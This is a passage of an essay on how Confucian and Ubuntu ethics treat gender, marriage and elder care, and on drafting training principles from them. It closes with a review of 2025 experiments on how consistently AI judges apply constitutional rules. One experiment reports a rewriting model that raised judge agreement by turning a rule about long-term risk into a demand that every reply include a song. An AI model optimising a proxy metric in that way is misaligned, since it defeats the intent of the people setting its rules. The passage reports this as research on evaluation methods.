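Rosenlee doesn't discuss the woman's situation, but her model suggests that the main duty would fall on the husband as a son, because people don't ordinarily owe a friend's mother the service they owe their own. His wife would help him as a friend would, and he would help her with her father. They couldn't leave their parents without care, because Rosenlee thinks no feminist should favour abandoning old people in the name of equality. Some of the help could come from the state. She points out that Mencius made widows,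 widowers, orphans and the childless a good ruler's first concern.

The weakness of ranking by ability is that it could reproduce the old division of labour, through which women have often gained their abilities. If a wife has nursed someone before and her husband never has, she is the better nurse, so the rule gives her the job. A commenter on Angle's post makes a similar point about hierarchies generally: they needn't be oppressive, but it is hard to find a real one in which race, class and sex don't affect who ends up on top.

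Another commenter suggests a partial remedy based on John Locke's example of a sergeant, who can order a soldier to march up to a cannon but can't make him hand over a penny. Similarly, a wife who knows more about money could lead only on financial decisions. A drafter who adopts Rosenlee's model should include this limit, since an unqualified instruction to defer to the abler spouse would let one spouse lead on everything.

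The friendship model of marriage does better on a wife's freedom to leave, which the old model denied her. Confucius advised a disciple to counsel a friend faithfully but to stop if the friend wouldn't listen. A wife in a friendship marriage could presumably leave on similar grounds.

### Whether ren is a form of care

Other writers look for equality in *ren* itself. Care ethics is a feminist approach that bases morality on caring relationships, above all the one between a mother and her child. In 1994 Chenyang Li compared it with *ren* and suggested that feminism could become "a new form of Confucianism". Care ethics and Confucian ethics both hold that relationships make people who they are, treat a family bond as the most important relationship, and trace morality to feelings such as compassion.

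Daniel Star and Lijun Yuan published replies to Li in 2002. Star argued that Confucian ethics is a kind of virtue ethics, not care ethics, and Yuan questioned whether *ren* could support a feminist ethics. In *Confucian Family for a Feminist Future*, Herr objects that *ren* and care require people to express their feelings differently. A carer in care ethics pays close attention to the other person's history, moods and needs, and tries to remove the emotional boundaries between them. *Ren* must be expressed through *li*, which requires *jing*, or respect. Herr takes her account of *jing* from the philosopher Sin Yee Chan, who describes it partly as taking a person's claims seriously, without being casual or playful. This respect keeps some distance even between parents and children, so Herr concludes that Confucian parents should be their children's teachers, not their friends.

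Herr is right that the manner differs, but she probably exaggerates the difference. Zengzi paid close attention to what his father wanted done with the leftovers, and Confucius wept for Yan Hui so bitterly that his students thought it excessive. Herr also admits that the classics say very little about how parents should show affection, so her picture of the restrained parent is partly her own construction.

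The dispute would affect how someone looks after the old woman. Care ethics would favour joking with her if she enjoys it, while Herr's view would favour more formal courtesy. The dispute matters less to who should look after her. Care ethicists hold that men and women should share the work, but they don't derive this from *ren*. Rosenlee notes that early critics of care ethics worried that praising care could increase the demand for women's unpaid work. A drafter who equates *ren* with care faces the same problem, because "choose the more caring response" could favour an answer that praises the daughter-in-law for giving up her job.

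Some prominent care ethicists, including Virginia Held and Nel Noddings, have rejected the connection between care ethics and Confucianism. Some feminists also fear that a feminism built on local traditions could disguise conservative aims. Rosenlee replies that feminists rarely worry about this when they borrow from Western philosophers. The complaint about a double standard is fair, but the danger is still real where conservatives already use Confucian language about the family.

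### Testing the old roles against ren

Herr therefore starts from Confucian ideas instead of care ethics. She relies on Chan's reading of gender roles in the *Analects* and the *Mencius*. According to Chan, the distinction between husband and wife in these texts concerns their functions, and the reasons for it came from the prejudices and conditions of the time and were not "theoretical". If this is right, a reformer can remove the roles without damaging the theory. But Mencius included distinction among the five norms, so he probably did not consider it optional.

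Herr then asks whether each inherited role is compatible with becoming a humane person, and argues that confining women to the home fails this test. It stunts their moral growth, as feminist critics also argue, because it keeps them from extending their concern beyond the family. It also violates the rule of reciprocity, that people shouldn't impose on others what they don't want for themselves, so a husband who would hate to stay at home has no right to require it of his wife.

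The argument from moral growth is the better one. Its proponents judge the old roles by an ideal that Confucians already hold, and they need to add only the premise that women can grow morally too. Mencius's claim that everyone has the beginnings of virtue supports that premise. The argument from reciprocity has a gap, because a traditional husband could say that if he were a wife, he would expect to stay at home. Herr answers that he must find out his wife's true preferences in a respectful conversation. That solves the problem, but only by giving a wife's preferences more weight than Mencius did when he told wives to comply.

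Herr keeps filial duty, ritual, and the family as the place where people learn *ren*, but drops the separate spheres for men and women. A woman may concentrate on her career and a man on the home, and a woman who never marries is still respectable if she fulfils her duties to her parents and relatives. Herr's ideal family is extended and includes both spouses' relatives.

In the woman's case, the husband should ask whether he would leave his own job to nurse her father. If he wouldn't, he can't demand that she do the same for his mother. The couple should then discuss the needs of both parents, and she may still choose to do the nursing. A rater could apply this fairly easily by checking whether the assistant asks what she wants. But if her family has trained her since childhood to put her in-laws first, we may not learn much from her stated preference.

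### Keeping the virtues and dropping the sex

Pang-White's role-based virtue ethics keeps the role ethicists' view that there is no self apart from relationships. A woman may be single and an employee, and later a volunteer, a wife and a mother, and her duties change with these roles. But powerful people usually decide what a role involves, so Pang-White judges women's roles by reciprocity, humaneness and moderation. She also revises chastity and filial duty, two virtues that feminists have criticised.

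Pang-White bases her argument about chastity on the history of the Chinese word, *zhen*, which originally meant being correct and firm. It appears 111 times in the main text of the *Book of Changes*, where she counts only five passages of advice specifically to women. In the *Analects* it appears once, as a quality of the exemplary man. The Han collection of women's biographies that praises Jing turned it into a mainly female virtue, and in later dynasties some widows killed themselves to prove they had it. Pang-White wants to restore the older meaning and apply it to both sexes.

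This makes the virtue fair but leaves less reason to call it chastity. Sarah Mattice, another contributor to the symposium, asks why feminists would want to keep it at all, given the harm people have done in its name. The general virtues of moderation and reciprocity could serve the same purpose. She tentatively answers that family and sexual life may need special sensitivity, since people can do so much good and harm there. A drafter could make that point without the word "chastity", which most readers and AI judges would associate with women's sexual conduct.

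The revision keeps more of filial duty. Pang-White argues that this duty never meant blind obedience. When Confucius says "Never disobey", he explains that he means serving one's parents according to ritual. She also cites his remark that fathers should be true fathers, and infers that children of an abusive or negligent parent may judge for themselves how much they owe. She thinks spouses who both earn should share housework and care, including the care of both sets of parents.

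On Pang-White's account, a wife still has a duty to help nurse her mother-in-law, but her husband has the same duty and owes as much to her father. This is more demanding than Rosenlee's model, which seems to make the duty to in-laws a matter of friendship. By the same reasoning about bad parents, a mother-in-law who had mistreated the wife would have a weaker claim to her help.

Only part of this equality comes from the older texts. Pang-White quotes Madame Liu, a sixteenth-century writer, who said that parents labour equally for sons and daughters, and that a son and a daughter-in-law should show the same care. But Madame Liu was writing about what the couple owe to the husband's parents. Pang-White makes the husband's duty to his wife's parents equal as well, which most helps a woman whose own father needs her.

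Equal duties can still conflict. Zhang retells the story of Yong Ji, who learned that her husband planned to kill her father on their ruler's orders. She asked her mother whether a father or a husband was closer, and her mother replied that any man could be her husband but she had only one father. Yong Ji warned her father, who killed her husband. Zhang says Confucians gave women no instructions for such conflicts, whereas Xunzi told men to follow rightness rather than their fathers. Pang-White concedes that there is no manual and says that people have to use wisdom to weigh the circumstances. If a woman has time to look after only one parent, Pang-White's principles don't determine which one.

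### Criticising the structure

Angle wants Confucians to recognise injustice in how a society is organised, not just in how individuals behave. For example, it may be unjust that most families expect the daughter-in-law to do the nursing, even if a considerate husband shares it. In his response to Pang-White, Angle asks whether revised roles and virtues are enough, and cites a dissertation by Subin Lee that argues they are not.

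Lee examined South Korea's laws and policies on family violence, abortion and women's poverty. She found that they closely resemble what modern advocates of Confucian ethics recommend, and that in practice they subject women to patriarchal authority for the sake of the common good. Her method is sensible because it tests how Confucian ideals work when a government acts on them. But the resemblance doesn't prove that the ideals caused the policies, and a feminist Confucian could reply that South Korea never tried the revised version of Confucianism.

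Angle thinks a theory that relies only on virtue and ritual will have trouble answering Lee. Following Mou Zongsan, a twentieth-century Confucian philosopher, he gives law priority over both in most conflicts. Virtuous people sometimes must restrain themselves so that others can act freely under the law, and women can then go to court to defend their rights. Angle admits that Confucians would have to reconcile this with Confucius's well-known dislike of lawsuits.

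Pang-White agrees that women need the law but thinks that virtue should come first. She points out that American governments have used their power to take land for the public good to clear poor neighbourhoods for developers, and that a law against sexual harassment fails if the people enforcing it lack courage. Her examples show that laws need good officials, but they don't show that virtue should prevail when it conflicts with the law, and a woman whose husband has no virtue to appeal to needs the law most.

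Mattice suggests that a sexist organisation needs people in power who will change the policies that define its roles. She connects this with the rectification of names, the Confucian idea that a role carries a standard its holder must live up to. Pang-White replies that this already presupposes virtue. Both are probably right, since reforming a role takes both the power to rewrite it and knowledge of what a good version would be.

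Hu (2024), in *Learned Women, “Leftover” Women, and “The Third Sex”*, criticises the division between inner and outer itself. People in China still stigmatise highly educated women and call them "leftover" if they are unmarried. Hu argues that the division gave too little moral and cultural value to what women achieved at home, and she proposes to reform it by valuing the inner sphere more. People would then recognise the daughter-in-law's nursing as a serious achievement. This recognition is worth having, but unless men also do the work, it may make it harder for her to refuse.

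An assistant can't change an institution in one conversation, but structural criticism can still affect its answer. The assistant can tell the woman that many families put this expectation on wives, so her reluctance isn't a character flaw. It can also mention care leave or public services instead of only suggesting ways to cope.

### Where the equality comes from

Each of these reconstructions combines something old with something new.

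| Reconstruction | What it takes from the tradition | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Feeling and family as the roots of morality | The view that both sexes should do the caring |
| Rosenlee | Friendship, with trust as its norm | The use of friendship as the norm for spouses |
| Herr | Moral growth beyond the family, and reciprocity | Weight for a wife's own preferences |
| Pang-White | Filial duty for sons and daughters alike | A husband's equal duty to his wife's parents |
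| Angle | The ideal of moral growth | Law and rights that can override virtue and ritual |

Rosenlee's *Confucian Feminism* (2024) openly combines Confucian and Western ideas. It proposes an ethic of care built from *ren*, filial care, friendship, ritual and the ideal of a great community. According to the contents list from the bookseller Akademika, one chapter pairs the American philosopher Eva Kittay's work on care with filial duty, and another combines *you* with *philia*, the Chinese and ancient Greek words for friendship.

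The Confucian tradition contains more support for equality than its critics sometimes allow. Hu describes women who argued from Mencius that they could become sages, the highest achievement in Confucian ethics. Empress Renxiaowen (1361–1407) was the first to say so openly. Madame Liu gave over 150 examples of real women and praised some whose talents surpassed their husbands'. In Korea, Im Yunjidang (1721–93) argued that men and women have equal moral potential. These writers did not extend their claim about virtue to social roles, and the empress still thought of a good wife as her husband's helper in the household. Modern feminists add that people with equal capacities shouldn't have their roles assigned by sex.

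Equality's origin doesn't determine whether it is right, but it may matter to the woman in the example. Hu observes that feminists outside the tradition can take the parts they like and leave the rest, while women who grew up in it have to defend their rights and argue with their own culture at once. An appeal to reciprocity lets this woman make her case to her husband's family in terms they may already accept.

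A drafter could defend "Spouses share the care of both sets of parents" as a reconstruction of a Confucian principle, but presenting it as what Confucius taught would be misleading. An honest label would call it a modern feminist version.

### Whether a feminist Confucianism is still Confucian

Some Confucians would reject even that label. Ren Jiantao, a Chinese political theorist whom Angle quotes, thinks that gender "is not a problem for Confucianism". He considers it reasonable to start from Western concerns and use Confucian ideas to address them, but thinks real Confucians will find the result "alien and strange". Angle describes Ren as quite liberal, so he is questioning what belongs to the tradition, not defending the old family. Jiang Qing, who is much more conservative, goes further and treats the ranking of the sexes as part of Confucianism's unchanging foundations.

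The women writers are good evidence against Ren's remark, because they were Confucians and wrote about what women could achieve long before the feminist movement. But the remark does describe most modern male theorists who write in Chinese. Angle says they ignored feminism throughout the twentieth century, though he has seen signs of change, such as Fang Xudong's 2022 book on Confucian and Daoist thought, which has three chapters on gender.

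Rosenlee replies to this kind of doubt that Confucianism has often changed. The yin-yang theory of the Han and Zhu Xi's rules of descent were innovations, and nobody says that Dong Zhongshu or Zhu Xi stopped being Confucian. This reply works well against Jiang, since one can't call a doctrine unchanging if scholars added part of its justification centuries after Confucius. But it doesn't show that every revision is acceptable, because a tradition can change so much that only its name remains.

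These reconstructions pass Gallie's test for contested concepts fairly easily. The test requires rival users to draw on a source whose authority they all accept, and the reconstructions appeal to Confucius and Mencius. Heisook Kim's test is harder, because she thinks that Confucian ethics without the ranked family adds little to care ethics.

The best answer to Kim is to find a case where the reconstruction gives different advice. Herr contrasts the Confucian family with a liberal view that lets people choose any plan of life as long as they follow the rules of justice. On the liberal view, the woman and her husband could agree to leave his mother to others and pursue their careers. Herr, Rosenlee and Pang-White would object, because they think the couple must make sure someone looks after her. Many feminists who have never read Confucius would agree, so the difference is modest, but a training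 principle can express it. "Spouses should share care fairly" allows both to refuse, since they share the refusal equally, while "spouses should together make sure that both sets of parents have care" does not.

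## Gender, age and conformity in Ubuntu

The Confucian classics tell wives to comply with their husbands, so Confucian feminists know which passages they have to revise. Ubuntu has no such classics, and its maxim "a person is a person through other persons" mentions neither sex nor age. Whether a principle based on the maxim treats everyone alike, as a drafter might expect, depends on who decides how fully someone has become a person, and by what standard.

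### How degrees of personhood become ranks

A scale of personhood is harmless as long as it measures how well people treat each other. Nobody needs to object if neighbours think more of a generous man than of a cruel one, even if they call the cruel one an animal, as Metz reports. The scale becomes a hierarchy when it measures other things.

Ifeanyi Menkiti, a Nigerian philosopher, gave the best-known account of personhood as something people acquire. *African communalism, persons, and the case of non human animals* quotes his claim that "it is the community which defines the person as person", rather than a fixed quality such as rationality, will or memory. Menkiti called people who belong to no community "mere danglers". He held that people become persons by taking part in social life, carrying out their obligations and winning recognition from the group.

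Carrying out obligations takes years, so older people rank higher. Metz describes a traditional view that dignity itself increases with a person's ubuntu, so elders, and especially ancestors, have the most dignity. Ranking by age is the milder kind of hierarchy, since most young people will grow old.

Men and women gain standing differently. Among the Shona of Zimbabwe, the ancestors who matter are mostly those of the male line, and a family without a son fears that its homestead will die out. Couples who have only daughters often keep having children until they have a son. Many Shona people also look down on women who choose not to marry, because they think a "real" woman earns respect through motherhood. In such a community, a woman's standing depends on marriage and children as well as conduct.

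Sex can even affect who counts as a person. The Shona word *munhu*, like *umuntu* in Zulu, can mean either a human being or a morally admirable one. When a baby is born, people may ask "*munhui?*" to find out its sex. Some will say that there is now a person if it is a boy, and that no person has been born if it is a girl. Those who say this don't think girls belong to another species, but it shows that the key word in a maxim about persons is not always gender-neutral. Okyere-Manu and Konyana (2018), in *Who is umuntu in Umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu?*, raise the same doubt about the maxim itself on behalf of women who share a husband in polygynous marriages among the Ndau people of southern Africa.

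### Can personhood be relational and gender-neutral?

Okyere-Manu and Konyana report that Wiredu and Gyekye hold personhood to be gender-neutral. Oyowe and Yurkivska (2014), in *Can a communitarian concept of African personhood be both relational and gender-neutral?*, think this conflicts with the claim that people acquire personhood in community. They first observe that African philosophy has paid little attention to gender violence and discrimination. They then show that Menkiti and Wiredu both treat personhood as unrelated to gender. Finally, they argue that an idea of personhood based on relationships and community is in fact gendered.

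Suppose a community expects a good man to speak in council and provide for his household, and a good woman to marry, keep her husband's secrets and nurse his parents. If people become persons by meeting the community's expectations, men and women have to do different things to become persons. A woman who speaks up in council may lose standing for doing what earns a man respect. A philosopher who says that such a community defines the person can't also say that personhood is the same for both sexes.

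Oyowe and Yurkivska consider a reply based on the work of the Nigerian anthropologist Ifi Amadiume, who held that gender in traditional African cultures was fluid and the sexes complemented each other without being unequal. They don't find her case convincing. *Complementary personhood and gender* has since defended a version of this reply, treating complementarity as part of personhood and arguing that Western feminist ideas of patriarchy don't fit every society. It is fair to warn against treating every division of roles as a ranking, but roles can complement each other and still be unequal, as a surgeon's and a hospital cleaner's are. Fluidity would be a better answer than complementarity, because a woman who could take up a man's role would not be stuck with her own.

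The argument is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. A community could have the same expectations of men and women, and its idea of personhood would then be both relational and gender-neutral. The conflict arises only when a philosopher takes a community's existing norms as the standard and those norms differ by sex. A drafter can avoid it by writing the norms down, but the standard would then come from the drafter, whereas Menkiti claimed that it comes from the community.

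In *Menkiti's normative communitarian conception of personhood as gendered, ableist and anti-queer*, Manzini (2018) argues that Menkiti's account of personhood marginalises at least one of three groups (women, disabled people and queer people) and that philosophers should therefore reject it. Oyowe has become more sympathetic to Menkiti and has written a book about him. In *Communal Social Architecture, Individual Capacities, and Menkiti's Personhood*, Ikuenobe reports that Oyowe now calls himself "a repentant critic" but does not deny the merits of the complaint that Menkiti's personhood is unfairly gendered.

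### Silence, care and the word ubuntu

Other critics focus more on how people use the word than on theories of personhood. Chisale (2018), in *Ubuntu as care*, names Mangena, du Toit and Manyonganise among the writers who think that ubuntu enforces patriarchy in African communities. Much of the evidence comes from Zimbabwe, where the Shona word for ubuntu is *hunhu*.

Some of the evidence concerns obedience. At the traditional Shona court, the *dare*, men make the decisions, and people commonly say that women should keep quiet. A proverb about roofs covering houses means that what happens in a home should stay there, which discourages women from telling anyone about a violent husband. One opponent of Zimbabwe's Domestic Violence Act of 2007 cited the proverb against it. Many women who go to the police later withdraw their complaints under pressure from people who think a real woman doesn't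 report her husband.

Zimbabwean society expects a woman to stay and nurse a husband who has AIDS. When the wife is ill, her husband often neglects her or sends her back to her birth family, and few people blame him because they believe men aren't natural carers.

A defender can say that these customs come from Shona patriarchy, not from the ethic. Men who tear the clothes off women in miniskirts and claim to be defending *hunhu* are plainly not showing compassion, and an admirer of ubuntu can condemn them in ubuntu's own terms. This is true, but critics can answer that people use the word *hunhu* itself to enforce the customs. Zimbabweans who disapprove of gay people ask "*Hunhuiko ihwohwo?*" (roughly "What kind of behaviour is that?"), which has *hunhu* as its root. A model that learned the word from such uses would learn the disapproval too.

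The tradition also gives mothers great respect. Among the Zezuru, a Shona group, a groom owes his bride's mother a cow of her own, and the Shona teach children not to anger their mothers, whose spirits may later protect them. Shona has many sayings that honour mothers but apparently few that tell husbands to love and respect their wives. This respect does little for a married woman without children, and it gives mothers a reason to accept the work that earns it.

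Chisale accepts that women do more of the caring than men but denies that ubuntu assigns it to them. Her evidence comes from interviews and focus groups held in Zulu in early 2015 with 20 men and 30 women aged 67 to 96 in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. One man recalled that when a storm destroyed an old person's house, all the neighbours, women and men, had to come and help. When someone died, the king's police climbed the mountain to announce it, and everyone except the children stopped what they were doing and went to the family.

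Her study is useful because most writing about ubuntu and gender relies on proverbs and philosophers, whereas she asked people who grew up with the practice. But the participants were volunteers describing how life used to be, and people tend to remember the best of the past. The man's examples are also emergencies, when many people tend to help in any community. They don't show who washed and fed a bedridden parent for three years, which is the work that critics say falls on women. So Chisale has good evidence that men had duties of care under ubuntu, but weak evidence that they shared the daily work.

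Chisale thinks that ubuntu's "fluidity and porousness" lets people abuse it to enforce patriarchy, which connects the vagueness and hierarchy objections. Confucian texts assign women their duties explicitly, whereas Ubuntu's maxim leaves so much open that people fill it in with their existing customs, including the ranking of men above women. The same could happen in training, where a judge told to "choose the response that shows more ubuntu" could easily prefer an answer that praises a woman for leaving her job to nurse her mother-in-law.

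A gender-neutral principle may still affect men and women unequally. *A feminist critique of ubuntu*, a thesis on citizenship education in Zimbabwe, finds that male privilege is hard to dislodge when a school policy prescribes ubuntu neutrally, as a series of observable ethics. Training principles usually describe observable behaviour too, because a judge can assess only what appears in the response. "Choose the response that encourages the user to care for ill relatives" doesn't mention women. But if families more often ask women to do the nursing, the assistant will in practice give that encouragement mostly to women.

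### Must people marry and have children?

Ranking by marriage and parenthood enters Metz's theory through judgment L, one of the twelve judgments he set out to explain. Judgment L is that it is *pro tanto* wrong not to marry and have children. According to the text in Ukpokolo, most Westerners agree that people should keep their marriage vows and look after any children they have, but judgment L adds some obligation to marry and have children in the first place. Metz specifies that the spouse must be of the opposite sex. He notes that African societies often permit polygamy, and even welcome it, because it produces more children.

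L counts against the life of a woman of forty who lives alone, sings in a choir and helps to raise her nieces. Stronger reasons may justify her life, but an equally kind married woman with children doesn't have to justify hers. A couple who can't have children have done nothing wrong, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but neighbours who rank people by parenthood will still rank them lower. A gay man fares worst, because he could satisfy L only by marrying a woman, and if he hid his reasons from her, he would be deceiving someone he is supposed to love.

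Metz explains L by saying that children enlarge the "we", but adopted children and nieces enlarge it too. His explanation therefore supports bringing up and befriending the young, but not a duty to do so within heterosexual marriage. Either the reason for L is something other than harmony, such as continuing the family line, or L is too narrow.

Metz's later principle gives L even less support, since a person can stay single without degrading anyone's capacity for friendly relationships. It also rules out forced marriage, because he values relationships partly for being freely chosen. But a family could still press a daughter to marry without forcing her, and an assistant is more likely to face the question of whether L gives her a reason to listen.

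The simplest solution is to drop L, the judgment about marriage and procreation. Metz narrowed the judgment about racial discrimination when a critic produced a good counterexample, and he could revise his list again here. The theory would keep five of the six judgments that make it distinctively African. It could no longer claim to explain what most admirers of ubuntu believe about the family, if Metz is right about what they believe.

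### Ubuntu feminism

Drucilla Cornell and Karin van Marle defend what they call ubuntu feminism. Chisale quotes their view that human beings are intertwined, and that this affects both how we see the world and what we are. They call this intertwinement "inherently ethical", meaning that people have obligations to others that they cannot escape. *A feminist critique of ubuntu* similarly finds room for feminist solidarity in ubuntu as a philosophy of interrelatedness.

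If ubuntu describes a condition that everyone is already in, nobody has to earn a place in it. A newborn girl is as entangled with other people as an elder is, so there are no degrees of personhood for elders or husbands to control. This answers the objection about graded personhood more completely than any other reply.

The reply is less useful on care, because everyone can have inescapable obligations while one person does all the work. The wife whose mother-in-law has had a stroke already knows she has obligations to her. She needs to know whether her husband is equally obligated, which doesn't follow from the fact that all human beings are intertwined.

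If the maxim is a call to become more of a person, as Metz thinks, it presupposes that some people are further along than others. Using only the idea of intertwinement keeps the relationships but removes this scale. This is also a substantial revision of Ubuntu, about as large as the change Rosenlee's model of marriage as friendship makes to Confucianism.

### A capacity that everyone has

Metz keeps the scale but limits what it can justify. He rejects the view that elders and ancestors have more dignity, because human rights have to be equal, and a scoundrel has the same right to life as Nelson Mandela. Since he bases dignity on the capacity for communal relationships, the unmarried woman, the gay man and the girl whose birth disappointed the neighbours all have full dignity.

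Metz applies the same idea to politics. If people are special partly because they can share a way of life, and are equally special, they are entitled to an equal say in collective decisions. This is a direct objection to a court where women must keep quiet, and it appeals to community, which the men at the court also value.

In *Why Personhood Is Not So Social* (2024), Metz also disputes that other people's recognition makes someone a person. He argues that community matters to personhood insofar as someone has lived up to norms of interpersonal morality. A widow whose in-laws refuse to acknowledge her can therefore be as much of a person as any of them. This answers the objection about gender only if the norms are the same for everyone. If a good wife must be silent and a good husband needn't be, she still has to do more than he does to earn personhood, even though elders no longer control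 her status.

The capacity view is better for ruling out serious abuse than for deciding how to divide ordinary work. Metz regards human rights violations as serious degradations of the capacity, such as slavery or torture, and a husband who never cooks does nothing comparable. Criticising him requires the rest of the theory, which defines solidarity as mutual aid. By that definition, a marriage in which the help goes only one way falls short.

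This revision is roughly similar in kind and size to Herr's and Pang-White's. All three keep the ideal of becoming a better person through relationships and add that sex doesn't affect what anyone is due. Metz says that people in southern Africa today should refashion ubuntu in light of our best current understanding of what is morally right. That is reasonable, but it means that a belief in equality helps shape his theory, so the theory can't be independent evidence that ubuntu was egalitarian.

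### Honouring relationships and obeying the group

Critics of African ethics most often complain that it restricts individual liberty too much, which some of them call the "dark side" of ubuntu. Metz answers that people can honour relationships without conforming to their group, since they should judge the group's norms by the ideal of communal relationships. Those relationships have to be "co-ordinated, rather than subordinated", so a family that accuses a daughter-in-law of neglecting communal relationships is itself failing to relate to her communally when it gives her orders.

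The distinction changes the advice an assistant would give. Suppose a woman writes that her relatives call her selfish because she doesn't want to marry. An answer urging her to reconsider could win under the principle "choose the response that better respects the community's values". The better answer under "choose the response that better helps her keep close and caring relationships, without anyone dominating anyone else" would help her explain her decision to her parents and stay close to them.

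Judgment K, against flouting communal norms, remains a difficulty here because one such norm is that women should marry. Metz can say that only norms which themselves express friendly relationships deserve weight. That would make the theory consistent, but it gives custom less authority than many people who speak of ubuntu would like. In practice it is the most radical of the three replies, because it allows anyone to reject any custom, including one that every elder accepts, by showing that it subordinates someone.

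Even so, Metz's view is easier to present as an interpretation of ubuntu than equal marriage is as an interpretation of Confucianism. Confucian feminists have to set aside one of the five norms Mencius listed, whereas Metz sets aside customs and proverbs, many of them specific to one people. Chisale's elders also give him some support from within the tradition.

The revision is also harder to complete because Ubuntu has no classic text. A drafter who leaves Mencius's remarks about wives out of a constitution knows what is missing. Ubuntu's ranking of people is spread across sayings, court customs and the ordinary use of words such as "respect" and "person", and an AI judge may have learned it from any of them. A principle drawn from Ubuntu therefore has to state equality explicitly, for example by adding that nobody's standing depends on age, sex, marriage or having children.

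## How human raters and AI judges apply vague principles

Adding a sentence about equal standing to an Ubuntu principle helps only if judges apply it. Two 2025 experiments tested written principles on AI judges, one measuring how often the judges agreed with each other and the other how often their choices matched people's. Neither took principles from Ubuntu or Confucian ethics, but both used Anthropic's 2023 list, which is full of the broad value words that a drafter working from either tradition would need.

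### How often five AI judges disagree

He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's list as requirements on a single response. For example, an instruction to choose the response that most encouraged freedom, equality and "a sense of brotherhood" became a rule that a response must encourage them. Five open models from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families served as judges. Each read English conversations between people and ChatGPT from the WildChat collection and answered yes or no to whether ChatGPT's reply complied with a rule.

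For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The judges agreed least on a rule requiring a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. All five agreed in only 6% of conversations, and the average entropy was 0.81 bits. A 4 to 1 split has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and a 3 to 2 split has 0.97.

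Different ideas of equality probably aren't the main cause of the disagreement. If someone asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe, a strict judge can say that the recipe doesn't recognise anyone's rights, while a lenient judge can say that it doesn't deny them. Constitutional AI never explicitly checks whether a principle applies to a conversation before using it, as He and colleagues point out. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the rule that a response must discourage and oppose torture makes a similar demand, and the judges disagreed about it in only 24% of conversations.

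"The response must strengthen the user's relationships" would raise the same question about the soup. Vagueness may cause fewer problems in Constitutional AI than in this experiment, since the judge only has to choose which of two answers better follows the principle. If neither recipe has anything to do with relationships, the judge's label should be near 0.5. If it isn't, something other than the principle is affecting the label.

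### Telling the judges how to read a rule

He and colleagues then took the five rules with the highest entropy and tried to reduce the disagreement without changing the rules. They wrote 12 instructions for interpreting rules, adapted from how American judges read statutes. One was to read a rule broadly, according to its purpose, and another was to read it narrowly, according to its words. Others were more technical, such as treating any list in a rule as complete. The panel applied each rule to 5,000 conversations, once with no instruction and once with each of the 12.

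| The response must... | Entropy with no instruction | Most effective instruction | Entropy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | Treat lists as complete | 0.55 |
| show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | Assume every word adds something | 0.57 |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | Treat lists as complete | 0.43 |
| make few unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | Read broadly, or read all parts as compatible | 0.40 |
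| show caution | 0.56 | Read all parts as compatible | 0.42 |

The best instruction removed between a quarter and a third of the entropy, which is useful but leaves a lot of disagreement. These figures slightly overstate the improvement, because the table shows only the lowest of 12 results for each rule, and the same instruction might do less well on new conversations.

No instruction worked best for every rule. The instruction to read broadly cut the entropy of the rule about assumptions from 0.59 to 0.40 but slightly raised that of the rule about human control, from 0.64 to 0.66. Reading for purpose helped less than lawyers who follow Fuller would expect, but the same instruction went with every rule, so it couldn't specify any particular rule's purpose and each model had to supply one. A drafter who writes "the purpose of this principle is to stop families from putting all the care on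 one person" gives a judge more guidance, though the experiment didn't test purposes stated this way.

### Rewriting the rules

In a separate experiment, He and colleagues changed the wording of rules instead. They used one judge, a Qwen model, and gave it the same 12 instructions so that it would act as 12 interpreters. Entropy here measures how much one model's verdict depends on how it is told to read the rules, so the numbers aren't comparable with those from the panel. A smaller Qwen model rewrote the five rules that scored worst on this measure.

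The researchers tried two ways of rewriting the rules. In one, they showed the smaller model three conversations the interpreters had disagreed on and asked it for ten new versions of the rule. They kept the version with the lowest entropy and repeated the process. In the other, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for revisions that lowered entropy and stayed close to the original wording. They scored the results on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

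| Original: the response must... | Revised: the response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation, family and property | not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
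| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These reductions are much larger than the ones from instructions. The first three revisions help by turning a duty into a prohibition. For example, a soup recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so strict and lenient readers can disagree about whether it meets a duty to oppose torture, but they agree that it doesn't violate a prohibition on condoning it.

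The new rule also allows some replies that the old one ruled out, such as changing the subject when a user boasts about beating a prisoner. He and colleagues asked seven people whether each of five revisions had substantially changed the rule's meaning, scoring "no" as 1, "unsure" as 0 and "yes" as −1. Most answered "no" for every revision, but the torture rule had the lowest average, 0.43.

Relational ethics would lose more than other ethical theories if drafters turned every duty into a prohibition to raise agreement among judges. Judges could easily apply a prohibition such as "Do not insult the user's parents", but Confucian ethics asks children to serve their parents, and Metz's Ubuntu asks people to help each other. An assistant trained only on prohibitions would learn not to damage relationships but would learn very little about building them.

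The low entropies may also mean less than they seem to. If one of 12 interpreters dissents, the entropy is 0.41, so an average of 0.027 means that at most about one conversation in fifteen had any dissent. Judges who pass nearly every response reach that figure easily, as the earlier example with kappa showed. The last two revisions are more puzzling, because "prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks" is hardly clearer to a human reader than "minimise long-term risks". Perhaps the judge rejected nearly every reply that didn't discuss risk. Entropy alone can't distinguish that from a real gain in clarity.

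The revision process can go badly wrong. Using the method with three difficult conversations, the smaller model turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting positive behaviour. The method selected this version because the interpreters disagreed less about it, but the annotators gave it an average of −0.86.

### Which principles match people's choices

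Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tested whether a judge that follows a principle picks the answers people prefer. They collected 185 principles from five sources:

- Anthropic's constitution
- a short set of principles about the good of humanity
- statements that American adults had voted on in Anthropic's public-input experiment
- a psychological theory of basic human values
- descriptions of civil and toxic comments by Jigsaw, a Google unit

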